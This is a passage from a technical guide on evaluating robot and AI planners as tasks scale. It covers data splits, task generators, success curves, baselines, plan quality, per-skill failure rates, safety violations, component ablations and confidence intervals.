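The same reasoning applies to the final test. Growing validation often reached almost the same sizes as the final evaluation. The final tasks were new, so the comparison between methods of choosing a policy is fair. But the winning policy was chosen partly because it did well at those sizes, so its score there is weak evidence of how it would do at sizes not used to choose it. The problem is more serious for the lookahead policies of Aichmüller and colleagues, because each score is the best of five checkpoints on the test tasks themselves.

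To measure how well a planner handles 40 to 60 blocks, an engineer could train it on up to 14, let validation grow from 15 to at most 30, and run the larger tasks once, after choosing the policy. If several policies solve everything up to 30 blocks, however, the engineer can't tell which of them would solve larger tasks. For a robot that will be put to use, it makes sense to measure performance this way first and then choose a policy again without the 30-block limit on validation, as long as the published figure comes from the first round.

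### The generator shapes the verdict

Even with a fixed number of objects, the kind of random task produced depends on the generator. The Blocksworld generator in Hoffmann's domain collection takes only the number of blocks as input, so plan length depends on the random arrangements. *Generating Instance Generators in PDDL Planning* (Müller, Rudolph and colleagues, 2026) reports that the competition's generator tends to produce only a few towers. A policy that handles many small towers badly would score misleadingly well on those tasks.

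Müller and colleagues use a language model to write programs that generate test tasks. The researcher supplies the domain, a program that checks whether a task is legal, and optional conditions such as "all blocks start on the table". The model writes a generator, and a test program runs it 20 times at each of ten task sizes. The model then revises its code using a report on the errors and on how varied the tasks are. After ten minutes, the system takes the generators that made the most valid tasks and picks the one whose tasks are most varied. Twenty generators for ten domains cost about $4 in total.

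Every task these generators produce has to pass the same checks, but one of them rejects only some unsolvable tasks. In a domain with dead ends, a planner could therefore lose coverage on tasks that have no solution, and a test designer would have to rule this out separately.

The researchers then ran several planners on 50 tasks at each of ten sizes, from 10 to 100 objects. In the Satellite domain, spacecraft have to point in given directions and take images, and each can power only one instrument at a time. A graph network and a program written by a language model both solved 80% to 100% of ordinary tasks. In a second version, every satellite starts with an instrument switched on. The network still solved nearly all of these tasks, but the program solved far fewer. The program had a bug that could make it fail if any instrument was on at the start, and the tasks used to develop it included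 no such case.

A different task generator could make this bug look like a failure to generalise to larger tasks, even though the bug has nothing to do with size. Suppose each satellite independently has a 5% chance of starting with an instrument on. Then 5% of tasks with one satellite would contain the trap, compared with 64% of tasks with 20 satellites, and the program's coverage would fall smoothly as tasks grew. A designer can check for this by comparing large tasks that contain a suspected trap with equally large ones that don't.

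Müller and colleagues gave two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, one minute to write a plan for each task in the Transport domain. On ordinary tasks, the share that each model solved quickly fell to almost zero as the number of objects rose. In a second version of the tasks, there is a single package with a vehicle already beside it, and its destination is one or two roads away, so the shortest plan always takes three or four actions. GPT-5.4-mini solved more than 75% of these tasks, while GPT-5.4-nano solved fewer than 50%.

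So a large number of objects was not enough to make GPT-5.4-mini fail. Its failures on ordinary tasks must have come largely from other things that increase in those tasks, such as the number of packages and the length of the plan. The one-minute limit may also have contributed, because longer plans take longer to write. If only ordinary tasks had been tested, the two models would have looked about equally bad at planning with many objects.

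### A crossed split for the blocks world

The easy Transport tasks add objects while the plan stays short. In another variant by Müller and colleagues, both grow together. All n blocks start on the table and the goal is a single tower, so the shortest plan always has 2(n − 1) skills and involves every block. BISON's block task also increases both, with 2n skills for n blocks. The six-block tests of Matoses Gimenez and colleagues increase only the plan length. Any of these tests can show a decline in success, but attributing it to object count or plan length requires varying the two separately.

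For the blocks world, such a test needs three quantities: the number of relevant blocks, the number of irrelevant blocks and the smallest number of skills that solves the task. Here a block is relevant if the goal mentions it or if the robot has to move it. A designer can build the tasks as follows:

1. Generate a random start and a random goal for the relevant blocks, with every one of them in the goal.
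2. Compute the shortest plan with an optimal planner, and file the task under that length.
3. Add the irrelevant blocks, standing on the table with nothing relevant above or below them.
4. Give all blocks random names, and discard duplicate tasks.

Step 3 does not change the shortest plan. Any plan for the original task still works, because the new blocks are not in the way. They can't provide a shortcut either, because if a plan temporarily puts a relevant block on an irrelevant one, putting it on the table instead takes just as many skills.

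Random tasks rarely have very short or very long plans for their size, so the designer has to build some of these directly. The designer can make a task with a short plan by starting from the goal and moving one or two blocks, and one with a long plan by starting with a tower and asking for the same tower with two neighbouring blocks swapped. In a tower of six, swapping the top two takes 8 skills, because both have to be put on the table before they can be stacked in the new order. Swapping the second and third takes 12, the third and fourth 16, and the fourth and fifth 20. All of these tasks have the same six blocks and nearly the same goal. Random tasks should still make up most of the test, since a planner could learn only the swapping pattern.

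The next table gives one possible split. "Train" marks the training tasks, and "select" marks those used to choose a policy. "Mix" and "test" mark the tasks in the final test, which the designer runs once. A dash means no such task exists, because k relevant blocks never need more than 4(k − 1) skills.

| Relevant blocks | Irrelevant blocks | 4 skills | 8 skills | 12 skills | 16 skills | 20 skills |
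|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | train | train | train | – | – |
| 4 | 2 | train | mix | mix | – | – |
| 6 | 0 | train | mix | mix | select | test |
| 4 | 4 | select | select | select | – | – |
| 8 | 0 | select | select | select | select | test |
| 4 | 6 | test | test | test | – | – |
| 10 | 0 | test | test | test | test | test |
| 10 | 6 | test | test | test | test | test |

The "mix" tasks combine familiar values in new ways. For example, training included tasks with two irrelevant blocks and tasks with 12-skill plans, but no task had both. If the planner fails on the mix tasks, it has trouble combining what it learned, and its results on larger tasks will be hard to interpret until that problem is fixed.

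Apart from the first and last rows, each row has a partner with the same total number of blocks. For example, the row with four relevant and six irrelevant blocks pairs with the row with ten relevant blocks. If a planner solves 12-skill tasks with ten relevant blocks but fails when six of the ten are irrelevant, it probably can't tell which blocks matter. A method that removes irrelevant objects before planning, such as that of Silver and colleagues, might help. If the planner fails on both but solves 12-skill tasks with four blocks, the total number of blocks is the more likely cause. Comparing results along the row for ten relevant blocks shows the effect of the horizon alone.

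A symbolic planner can run all of this quickly, and the designer can extend the tests as Gros and colleagues do, raising one quantity at a time until coverage collapses, which gives three curves instead of one. Tests on a real arm have to use a smaller set. Four groups of 12-skill tasks, combining four or ten relevant blocks with zero or six irrelevant ones, show the effect of each kind of block and whether the two together do more harm than either alone. Adding 4-skill and 20-skill tasks with ten relevant blocks shows the effect of the horizon.

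In tasks for a robot arm, added blocks also crowd the table and hide each other from the camera. The designer can keep the gaps between blocks constant by spreading them over a larger area, but then the arm has to reach further and each skill takes more control steps. Alternatively, the designer can vary crowding separately by repeating some tasks with the same blocks placed close together and far apart.

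### What ToyBlocks could add

*ToyBlocks*, a simulator announced by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in November 2026, could supply many of these tasks with realistic physics. In it, a robot arm pushes, flips and stacks blocks on a table. A planner works out which skills a task needs and records demonstrations without a person steering the arm. Researchers can choose what kinds of demonstrations to generate and keep other tasks out of training. Some blocks have letters or pictures on their faces, so the robot may have to turn a block over to tell where it belongs.

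The public dataset, as described in a PyTorch Korea forum summary also titled *ToyBlocks* (2026), contains about 83,000 successful demonstrations of stacking three blocks in scenes with 4 to 10 blocks. The files record the goal and the symbolic state. The plans have 1 to 18 skills with a median of 5 according to the dataset's own statistics, though Ai2's announcement gives about 6 to 12. The data therefore vary the number of extra blocks and the horizon, but every tower has three blocks. To vary the number of relevant blocks, researchers would have to generate taller towers themselves. Goals are symbolic facts about which block is on which, so taller towers are easy to specify, but researchers would need to check separately whether the simulated arm can build them reliably.

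Two features of this world complicate a crossed split. First, adding flips is a convenient way to vary the horizon because it lengthens the plan without adding blocks, but flips may fail more often than ordinary placements. A plan with three flips can therefore differ in difficulty from one with three extra placements, even though both use the same number of skills, so the number of flips should stay constant when the horizon varies. Second, extra blocks can also lengthen the plan, because the robot may have to clear space beside a block before flipping it. A designer should therefore classify blocks by running the planner with and without them, not by whether the goal mentions them.

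The dataset also leaves out failed demonstrations, so difficult starting positions are rarer in it than in the tasks the simulator generated. This matters more if part of the data is used as a test set. Suppose the demonstrator succeeds on 95% of short tasks and 50% of long ones. Dropping its failures removes 5% of the short tasks but half of the long ones, probably the harder half, so a planner's success rate will seem to fall less with task length than it really does. A test set should keep every solvable task, including those the demonstrator failed.

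## What should be recorded besides the success rate?

Planners that behave in opposite ways can have the same success rate when it is averaged over task sizes. Suppose a tester runs two planners on 100 tasks at each size.

| Blocks | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner A | 95% | 85% | 75% | 65% | 55% | 45% | 35% | 25% | 15% | 5% |
| Planner B | 5% | 15% | 25% | 35% | 45% | 55% | 65% | 75% | 85% | 95% |

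Planners A and B both average 50%. B's curve is unusual but possible, for example if its developers trained it only on crowded tables. The average also depends on which task sizes the tester included. On tasks with one to five blocks, A averages 75% and B averages 25%.

A curve of success against task size, which Scale and SumCov summarise, shows this difference. It doesn't show how well a perfect planner would do on the same tasks, where runs fail, or what the robot knocks over on the way.

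### Floors and ceilings

The ceiling is the success rate of an expert or an exact planner under the same limits, and it can be well below 100%. *LERa* (2025), a paper on replanning, gave simulated agents a correct plan and near-perfect skills. In two simulators they succeeded every time when nothing in the scene had changed, but in ALFRED, a household benchmark, they completed about 75% of tasks. Simulator bugs caused about five percentage points of the shortfall. A planner that scores 70% on the same ALFRED tasks is therefore close to the ceiling.

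The floor is what a robot achieves by choosing at random among legal actions. In *GADAR*, Mangannavar, Dugar and Tadepalli (2026) measured it when testing a policy that takes the domain's rules as part of its input, so it can run on domains it never trained on. They trained the policy on small tasks from seven of eight domains and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each domain. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved in some of these unseen domains.

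| Unseen domain | Random, small tasks | GADAR, small tasks | Random, large tasks | GADAR, large tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisitAll | 99.7 | 100 | 6.0 | 68.0 |
| Miconic | 88.3 | 36.3 | 1.1 | 19.0 |
| Spanner | 23.4 | 43.4 | 13.8 | 29.2 |
| Logistics | 0 | 9.9 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Mean of all eight | 28.9 | 36.2 | 3.3 | 22.6 |

On large tasks, GADAR solves 22.6% and random choice solves 3.3%, so most of GADAR's score comes from what the network learned. In Miconic, GADAR's success rate falls from 36% to 19% as tasks grow, while random choice falls from 88% to 1%, so the policy goes from much worse than random to much better. Without the random baseline, GADAR's drop would look like an ordinary failure to generalise.

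The random baseline has to use the same execution rules as the policy. The program that runs GADAR detects when the robot returns to an earlier state and then switches to another action. On a small task, this rule alone can be enough to reach the goal, so if the baseline lacked it, we would wrongly attribute its effect to the policy. A barely trained network is a poor substitute for random choice. It solved only 2.6% of the small Miconic tasks because it consistently favours certain actions instead of exploring.

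Testers sometimes combine the three rates into one score:

(success − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

With a ceiling of 100%, GADAR scores 20% on large tasks. On small VisitAll tasks it would score 100%, even though its success rate is only 0.3 percentage points higher than that of random choice, the floor. The score is meaningless when the floor is almost as high as the ceiling, so it is safer to publish the planner's success rate, the floor and the ceiling at every task size.

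### Plan quality

A planner can reach the goal and still waste most of its moves. Mangannavar and colleagues measure this as

plan quality = total length of the reference plans / total length of the planner's plans,

counting only tasks that both the planner and the reference solve. On small VisitAll tasks, where success rates could not separate GADAR from random choice, GADAR's plans averaged 36 steps and random ones 107. The reference plans averaged 29, so the qualities are about 0.8 and 0.27.

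Leaving unsolved tasks out of the quality measure favours planners that solve only easy tasks. Suppose one planner solves only ten easy tasks, each with the shortest possible plan of 10 steps. Its quality is 1. Another finds the same ten plans and also solves ten hard tasks, taking 100 steps on each where 50 would do. Its quality is (100 + 500) / (100 + 1,000) = 0.55, although it does at least as well on every task. Comparing the planners only on tasks that both solve removes the bias, and each then scores 1. The planning competition's score also avoids it, because unsolved tasks score zero, so the first planner gets 10 points out of 20 and the second gets 15.

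Measured plan quality also depends on the reference plan. GADAR uses the first plan LAMA finds, which may not be the shortest, so quality can exceed 1. If the reference planner fails on the largest tasks, those tasks drop out of the calculation. In the blocks world, a tester can instead use a lower bound of 2(n − q) skills for n − q misplaced blocks, which is easy to compute at any size. This somewhat understates plan quality, but it covers every task the learned planner solves.

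It also helps to record what the wasted moves were. In *Compiling and Benchmarking Task-State Horizons for Embodied Agents* (2026), language-model agents usually chose actions that were possible in the current state but had trouble avoiding redundant ones. This suggests they lost track of what they had already done, which is a different problem from choosing a roundabout plan.

### The failure rate of each skill

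If a tester records the skill at which each run fails, the failure rate can be estimated separately for every position in the plan:

failure rate at skill k = runs that fail at skill k / runs that reach skill k.

Statisticians call this a hazard rate and use it to study how long patients survive or machines last. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies the simplest version, a constant hazard rate, to AI agents, which gives the p^H model.

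The next table shows invented counts for two planners, each with 200 runs of a six-skill task.

| Skill | Steady planner: reach | Fail | Rate | Fading planner: reach | Fail | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 20 | 10% | 200 | 4 | 2% |
| 2 | 180 | 18 | 10% | 196 | 8 | 4% |
| 3 | 162 | 16 | 10% | 188 | 13 | 7% |
| 4 | 146 | 15 | 10% | 175 | 19 | 11% |
| 5 | 131 | 13 | 10% | 156 | 23 | 15% |
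| 6 | 118 | 12 | 10% | 133 | 27 | 20% |

Both planners finish 106 runs, a success rate of 53%. The steady planner needs more reliable skills. The fading planner's skills work well at first, so its developers should look for something that builds up during a run, such as drift in the arm's position or a growing record that causes a language model to make mistakes. The difference matters more on longer tasks. With six more skills, the steady planner would complete 28% of runs if each skill still failed 10% of the time, while the fading planner would complete about 14% even if its failure rate stopped rising at 20%.

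The number of failures at each skill is misleading without the number of runs that reached it. The steady planner's failures fall from 20 to 12 because fewer runs reach the later skills, not because those skills are easier.

A failure rate that rises from skill to skill doesn't prove that errors build up, since the hardest skill may simply come last. Repeating one kind of skill, or shuffling the order where the task allows it, distinguishes these explanations. A mix of easy and hard scenes pushes the combined rate down over the course of the task. If the failure rate is always 5% in half the scenes and always 30% in the other half, the combined rate falls from 17.5% at the first skill to 9.5% at the sixth, because most of the runs that get that far are in easy scenes.

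When tasks differ in length, the count for skill k should include only tasks with at least k skills, as in *Rethinking World-Action Model for Compositional and In-Context Robotic Manipulation* (2026). Otherwise a run that finished a short task would count as failing to reach the later skills. The tester also has to decide in advance whether a block that the robot drops and picks up again is a failure. Recording both the first slip and the final outcome makes sense, since replanning affects only the final outcome.

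The skill at which a run stops may not be the one that caused the failure. For example, a crooked grasp during the first skill may not matter until the block topples during the second. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026), a test of household robots, records the first unfinished subgoal and gives the same caveat about that record.

### Partial progress

On hard tasks, every planner's success rate may be close to zero, but a measure of partial progress can still distinguish between them. CALVIN gives the robot chains of five instructions and reports the average number it completes in a row. *ELMO* completes an average of 4.08, compared with 3.33 for the strongest model it was compared against.

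An average of 4.08 instructions completed out of 5 is consistent with very different rates of finishing the whole chain. If every instruction had the same chance of failure, the robot would finish 71% of chains, and an average of 3.33 would correspond to 49%. But a robot that finishes every instruction in 82% of chains and none in the rest also averages about 4.1, as does one that always completes the first four instructions and completes the fifth in only 8% of chains. The fractions of chains in which the robot completes each of the five instructions are more informative, and testers already need them to compute the average.

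Testing each stage alone can overstate performance even more. *DexArena* (Ping, Hu and colleagues, 2026) divides ten robot-hand tasks into 30 stages. Six learning methods averaged between 28% and 61% success on separate stages. On whole tasks, four of them never succeeded, and a fifth, an imitation learner called ACT, averaged 1.2%. The published table shows zero on all ten tasks for the sixth, the vision-language-action model π0.5, but only four of those zeros are final, so its whole-task average is not yet known.

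ACT's comparison of whole tasks with their separate stages is fair because both use the same trained networks. The environment switches to the next network when a stage is complete. If each stage worked as well in sequence as it does alone, the success rate on the whole task would be the product of the stages' success rates.

| Task | ACT's success at each stage alone | Product | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
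| Meal preparation | 100%, 88%, 44% | 39% | 0% |
| Cabinet and pouring | 94%, 68%, 62%, 100% | 40% | 0% |
| Juice preparation | 100%, 92%, 100%, 26%, 66% | 16% | 0% |
| Package opening | 44%, 88% | 39% | 4% |

Where the success rates of the separate stages multiply to about 40%, 50 full runs should give about 20 successes, but ACT had at most two. The failure rates of individual stages explain only part of this loss. The rest probably comes from hand-offs between stages, because each separate test starts from a state that suits its stage. In furniture assembly, however, ACT succeeded in 8% of full runs despite scoring 0% on the last stage alone, so a separate test can also start from an unusually bad state.

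Partial credit can hide serious failures. *Unified Visual-Tactile-Action Modeling from Human Demonstrations for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) gives a robot 0.7 for turning several pages when it should turn one. It reports the average of these scores as a "success rate", but warns against reading it as the share of completed tasks. In *X2Real*, the progress score never goes down, so a robot that places a cup and then knocks it off the shelf keeps the points for placing it. *RoboChallenge* (2025) deducts half a point for each retry, so a run that succeeds after many retries can score lower than one that fails at the last step.

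### The task length at a given success level

A curve of success against task length can be reduced to the length at which success falls to some level, such as 50% or 90%. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, does this for software tasks, measuring length by how long a task takes a skilled person. According to METR (2026), its model of the success rate on a task of length t is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t))).

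Here h is the length at which success is 50%, and β is how steeply success falls around that length. For a robot, the length t could be the number of skills. The success rate is 90% at a length of h / 9^(1/β).

Suppose one planner has h = 20 skills and a shallow curve with β = 1, and another has h = 12 and a steep curve with β = 3. The first planner has a 50% success rate on tasks of 20 skills, and the second on tasks of 12. At a 90% success rate, however, the first planner's task length falls to 2.2 skills, while the second's is 5.8. The 90% length is probably the better guide for a robot that works unsupervised, but the 50% length is easier to estimate because both successes and failures are common at that length.

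Under the p^H model, this reversal cannot happen because all curves have the same shape. The 90% length is always ln(0.9)/ln(0.5), or 15%, of the 50% length. GPT-6 Astra's results in *LADDER* are close to the model, which predicts a 50% length of 6.6 placements, compared with a measured length between five and six. The planner of Matoses Gimenez and colleagues was very different, with a success rate that stayed above 90% up to six skills and was near zero beyond twelve.

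The recorded length has to be the number of skills the task requires, not the number the robot used. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. If the tester recorded the length as eighty, the planner's own mistakes would make the task look longer and its failures more excusable.

These lengths can also look more precise than they are. METR put the 50% length of Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. METR also warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its task suite. A test of robots has the same problem if even its longest tasks are easy. If a planner still succeeds 95% of the time at the largest tested size, one can report only that its 90% length lies beyond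 that size. For a planner like B, whose success rises with size, the full curve should be reported.

### Time, steps and money

Planning time can make a planner useless on large tasks before its success rate falls. To see how fast a cost c grows with the number of objects n, a tester can compare two sizes:

growth exponent = ln(c₂/c₁) / ln(n₂/n₁).

If planning takes 2 seconds with 10 objects and 32 seconds with 40, planning time grows as the number of objects raised to the power ln 16 / ln 4 = 2, so doubling the number of objects makes planning take about four times as long. If this exponent keeps rising from one pair of sizes to the next, planning time may be growing exponentially.

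Averaging the time over solved tasks, as Silver and colleagues do, is reasonable when failures are rare, but when they are common it hides how much the time grows with task size. Suppose the time limit is 60 seconds, and at some size half the tasks take 20 seconds and the rest hit the limit. The average is 20 seconds over solved tasks and 40 over all tasks, and the second figure would be higher without the limit. On still larger tasks, the solved-only average may even fall, because only the easiest tasks are solved. Failures can also be quick, as when a robot gives up after one bad grasp, and then including them makes the planner look fast. Reporting the times for successes and failures separately avoids both problems.

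Planners can rank differently by cost per completed task, which Playground uses in its forecast, than by success rate. In *EmbodiedLab* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), language models carried out 35 science experiments with a simulated robot arm. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 41.4% of them and GPT-6 Astra on 35.7%. But Opus 5.5 used 31.5 million input tokens per attempt, or about 76 million per success, while GPT-6 Astra used 20.2 million per attempt, or about 57 million per success. Kimi K3 succeeded 8.6% of the time and used 102.5 million per attempt, or about 1.2 billion per success.

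Evaluations should record planning time and motion time separately, since a faster computer shortens only planning. A third useful figure is the number of steps a run takes divided by the number the task requires. This ratio is 4 in the twenty-operation example. If the ratio rises with task size while the success rate stays the same, the robot is relying more on retries.

### Damage along the way

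Most benchmarks count a run as a success if the goal holds at the end, even if the robot slammed a bottle into the shelf on the way. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds safety checks to existing simulated tasks without changing the tasks or the policies. The checks cover eight kinds of violation, such as a contact force above 200 newtons, a bystander object that moves more than 5 mm, or a held object that tilts more than 15 degrees. The table shows results for five policies on the same 900 kitchen episodes.

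| Policy | Success | Episodes without a violation | Successful but unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 | 43.1% | 52.0% | 20.0% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 53.6% | 51.0% | 24.6% |
| PRTS | 64.1% | 51.2% | 30.4% |
| WorldDreamer | 68.3% | 48.9% | 31.1% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 81.9% | 50.1% | 37.7% |

The success rate almost doubles from the first policy to the last, while the safety rate stays near 50%. For each of the five policies, almost half of the successful runs are unsafe.

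The absolute violation rates depend on the thresholds the researchers chose, but halving or doubling those thresholds changed the ranking of the policies only slightly. On one task, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful run of every policy broke a rule, so the task or the rule may be flawed. Failed runs also need checking, since 58% of them contained a violation across all 18,000 episodes, compared with 22% of successful runs.

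*ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) found that stronger models tended to be safer, so success and safety can improve together. But neither benchmark varies the size of the task. *SafeManip* (2026) comes closer by grouping household tasks by length and counting violations per event that makes a safety rule apply. Robots broke the rules in a greater share of these events when tasks were longer. The same comparison on LIBERO showed no such increase, but LIBERO has no long tasks by *SafeManip*'s standard.

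Without a count of hazards per opportunity, longer tasks look more dangerous just because they give the robot more chances to break something. *SafeLoop* (2026) reports 1.03 hazard events per 1,000 steps for a set of models, and 0.21 with an added system that backs away from imminent hazards. Task success stayed about the same. At the original rate, a 200-step task would average about 0.2 events and a 2,000-step task about two. The owner of a kitchen where the robot works cares about events per task, and the developer also needs the rate per opportunity. A robot that drops and regrasps blocks may keep the same success rate, but each attempt adds a chance of damage.

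Damage can also be low because little happened. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) interprets its safety cost alongside completion and episode length, because less can go wrong in an episode that ends early.

An irreversible error is an action that makes the goal unreachable. In a symbolic domain, a tester can find one by running an exact planner after every action of a failed run. This is rarely possible with a physical robot, but the tester can change how many errors are recoverable. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) has a setting that enlarges the region from which a simulated robot can't recover. The best path to the goal stays open at every setting, so a drop in success reflects lost recoveries and not a harder task. On a table, a tester could make a similar comparison by adding a raised rim that stops blocks from falling off. If success with ten blocks is 80% with the rim and 50% without it,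 falls that the robot can't undo account for the 30-point difference.

### Which part failed

People often sort failures by watching recordings. *EmbodiedBench* (2025) did this for 110 failed episodes of GPT-4o, a 2024 model. It attributed 55% of failures in household tasks to planning and 4% to perception. In manipulation tasks, the figures were 44% and 33%. But the 44% includes inaccurate gripper positions, which other researchers would call a failure of perception or motion. Such labels also don't show whether the run would have succeeded without the error.

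Evaluators can measure how much one part of the system limits the success rate by replacing it with a perfect one and recording how much the rate rises. For a block-stacking robot, the simulator can supply the true block positions, an exact planner can supply the plan, or the program can move each block directly to where the skill should put it.

Gao, Zheng and colleagues made such replacements in five of their experiments. The model normally has to work out a method, carry it out with the arm, and read the instruments through cameras.

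| Left to the model | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method, acting and reading | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Acting and reading | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Method and reading | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Reading only | 80% | 70% | 40% |

Giving the models the method made no difference when they had to act themselves, while perfect acting raised success by 70 to 80 points, so the bottleneck was physical. In a separate test, true depth measurements and a motion planner that avoids collisions changed success by at most 10 points, which narrows the problem to grasping and placing. Surprisingly, success fell when the models received the method in addition to perfect acting (last row). They followed the written steps too rigidly, for example by reading a pointer before it had settled.

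Replacing one part at a time with a perfect version can understate each part's importance. If perception, planning and motion each work half the time, independently, the whole system succeeds in 12.5% of runs, and perfecting any one part raises this only to 25%. The three gains total 37.5 points, far less than the 87.5-point shortfall. It is also worth testing an otherwise perfect system with one real part at a time. In this example, each real part would lower the success rate by 50 points.

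Testing with a perfect component can also make a planner look better than it is. The low-level controller in *Towards a Systematic Study of Embodied System 2 over Full Task Execution Cycles* (2026) moves objects by changing their positions directly. This isolates high-level decisions for testing, but on a crowded table a plan could succeed even though no arm could carry it out.

Where no perfect part exists, a tester can look for the step that made success impossible. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (2026) recommends checking whether each step could have succeeded from the state in which it began. If it could not, an earlier step caused the failure. In simulation, a tester can check this by restoring the state before the failed step and having an expert controller attempt the step. The paper's experiment did not test this recommendation.

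The weakest part can change as tasks grow, so these tests need repeating at several sizes. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) swapped the rule that decides when a robot should stop one skill and start the next. When a separate detector checked whether each skill had worked, instead of a vision-language model setting the skill's duration, success rose from 72% to 75% on short tasks and from 44% to 57% on long tasks. A developer who tested only short tasks would have had little reason to work on the stopping rule.

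## How many trials are needed, and what can be said about sizes never tested?

Ten successes in ten trials sound like proof that a robot works. But a robot with a true success rate of only 74% would get the same result in about one test in twenty. Statisticians therefore give 74% as the lower bound at 95% confidence. After n trials without a failure, the bound is

0.05^(1/n).

If a planner succeeds in all of 30 trials, we can be 95% confident that its true success rate is at least 90%. Showing a rate of at least 99% with the same confidence takes 299 trials without a failure, or 473 with one failure. If a trial with ten real blocks takes ten minutes, including putting the blocks back, 299 trials take about 50 hours and cover only one task size.

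A good robot can also fail such a test by chance. A robot that succeeds 99.5% of the time has a 22% chance of 299 successes in a row, while one that succeeds 99.9% of the time has a 74% chance. If the robot's true success rate is close to the rate the tester wants to show, the test needs many more trials and has to allow for some failures.

### An interval at every size

When some trials fail, a tester can report an interval of plausible success rates. The exact interval, also called Clopper–Pearson, leaves out a rate only if it would give a result this high or higher, or this low or lower, less than 2.5% of the time. The Wilson interval is a simpler approximation. If p is the observed rate in n trials and z is 1.96, its ends are

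(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

| Successes | Exact 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 69–100% | 72–100% |
| 8 of 10 | 44–97% | 49–94% |
| 40 of 50 | 66–90% | 67–89% |
| 160 of 200 | 74–85% | 74–85% |

The exact interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, but it is usually wider than necessary. The Wilson interval is narrower and contains the true rate about 95% of the time on average, though less often for some true rates. Both are better than the textbook formula p ± 1.96·√(p(1 − p)/n), which gives an interval of zero width after ten successes in ten trials.

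Each task size needs its own confidence interval for the success rate. Suppose a robot attempts ten tasks at each size from one to ten blocks and succeeds in 95 of the 100. The pooled 95% interval is 89% to 98%, but if all five failures came at ten blocks, the interval for that size is 19% to 81%. If ten separate intervals each have a 95% chance of containing the true rate, and are independent, there is only a 60% chance that all ten do. To be 95% sure of all ten lower bounds together, a tester can compute each at 99.5% confidence, but then the lower bound for a size with ten successes in ten attempts is only 59%.

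Repeating the same task adds less information than running a new one. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) describes a shirt-folding experiment in which two policies each ran 25 times, five times from each of five starting arrangements. Both always succeeded from three of the arrangements and mostly failed from a fourth. If the arrangement determined the outcome, 25 runs would give no more information than five. Similarly, ten attempts at one ten-block task reveal little about other ten-block tasks.

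### Training the model again

Training starts from random weights and presents the data in random order, so a second run on the same data produces a different model. The two models can agree on every small task and differ on large ones. Suppose the training tasks have towers of at most three blocks, and the robot has to uncover the bottom one. One network might learn to remove every block above the target, while another learns to remove the top two. Both rules always work on a tower of three, but on a tower of five the second leaves two blocks above the target. Researchers call this underspecification, because the training data do not determine which rule the network learns.

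Estimating how often training produces the bad rule requires several training runs, not just more trials of one model. Chen and colleagues plot the median and range of BISON's three trained models, each tested on ten episodes per object count. But if a fault affects one training run in five, there is about a 50% chance that none of the three models has it. With fourteen models, there is about a 95% chance that at least one does.

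Chance can also produce a wide gap between models' scores. If all three models had a true success rate of 80%, the highest and lowest scores on ten episodes each would typically differ by about 20 percentage points.

To see how to divide a testing budget, let m be the number of models, k the number of trials of each, s² the variance of the true success rate between models, and v the average variance of a single trial. The standard error of the average is

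√(s²/m + v/(mk)).

The next table assumes an average success rate of 80% and a standard deviation between models of 15 points.

| Models | Trials of each | Total trials | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 30 | 11 points |
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 9 points |
| 10 | 3 | 30 | 8 points |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 6 points |

Testing ten models with three trials each gives a better estimate than testing three models with 100 trials each, and takes a tenth of the robot time. It requires seven more training runs, which take little compute for a graph network but a great deal for a vision-language-action model.

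Someone who will install one trained model needs trials of only that model, but a claim that a method generalises to ten blocks requires testing several models trained with that method. Even careful studies often lack the resources to do this. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, the TRI LBM Team (2025) ran 1,800 trials on real robots at Toyota Research Institute, but its intervals cover only the trained models it tested and exclude variation between training runs. The team lists this as an important limitation.

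### Comparing planners on the same tasks

Comparing two planners takes fewer trials if both attempt the same tasks. Suppose A solves 35 of 50 tasks and B solves 42. If they attempted different tasks, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 10% of the time between equally good planners. If they attempted the same tasks, the tester can look only at those that one planner solved and the other didn't. If B alone solved eight and A alone solved one, equally good planners would produce a split at least that uneven 4% of the time. If B alone solved 15 and A alone solved eight, the totals are the same, but the chance is 21%. A report should therefore give the number of tasks that each planner alone solved, as well as the two success rates.

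A symbolic planner can face exactly the same task twice. On a real table, someone has to put the blocks back, and Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend several precautions:

- Write the success criteria in advance. Three of the researchers once watched a robot pour ice into a sink and then tip the cup over while putting it down. Two counted it as a failure and one as a success.
- Match the starting scenes, for example by overlaying a picture of the intended scene on the live camera image.
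- Alternate the policies within one session, without telling the evaluator which one is running.
- Have someone other than the person who recorded the demonstrations run the tests, because demonstrators know how to set up a scene that suits the robot.
- Report counts as well as percentages.

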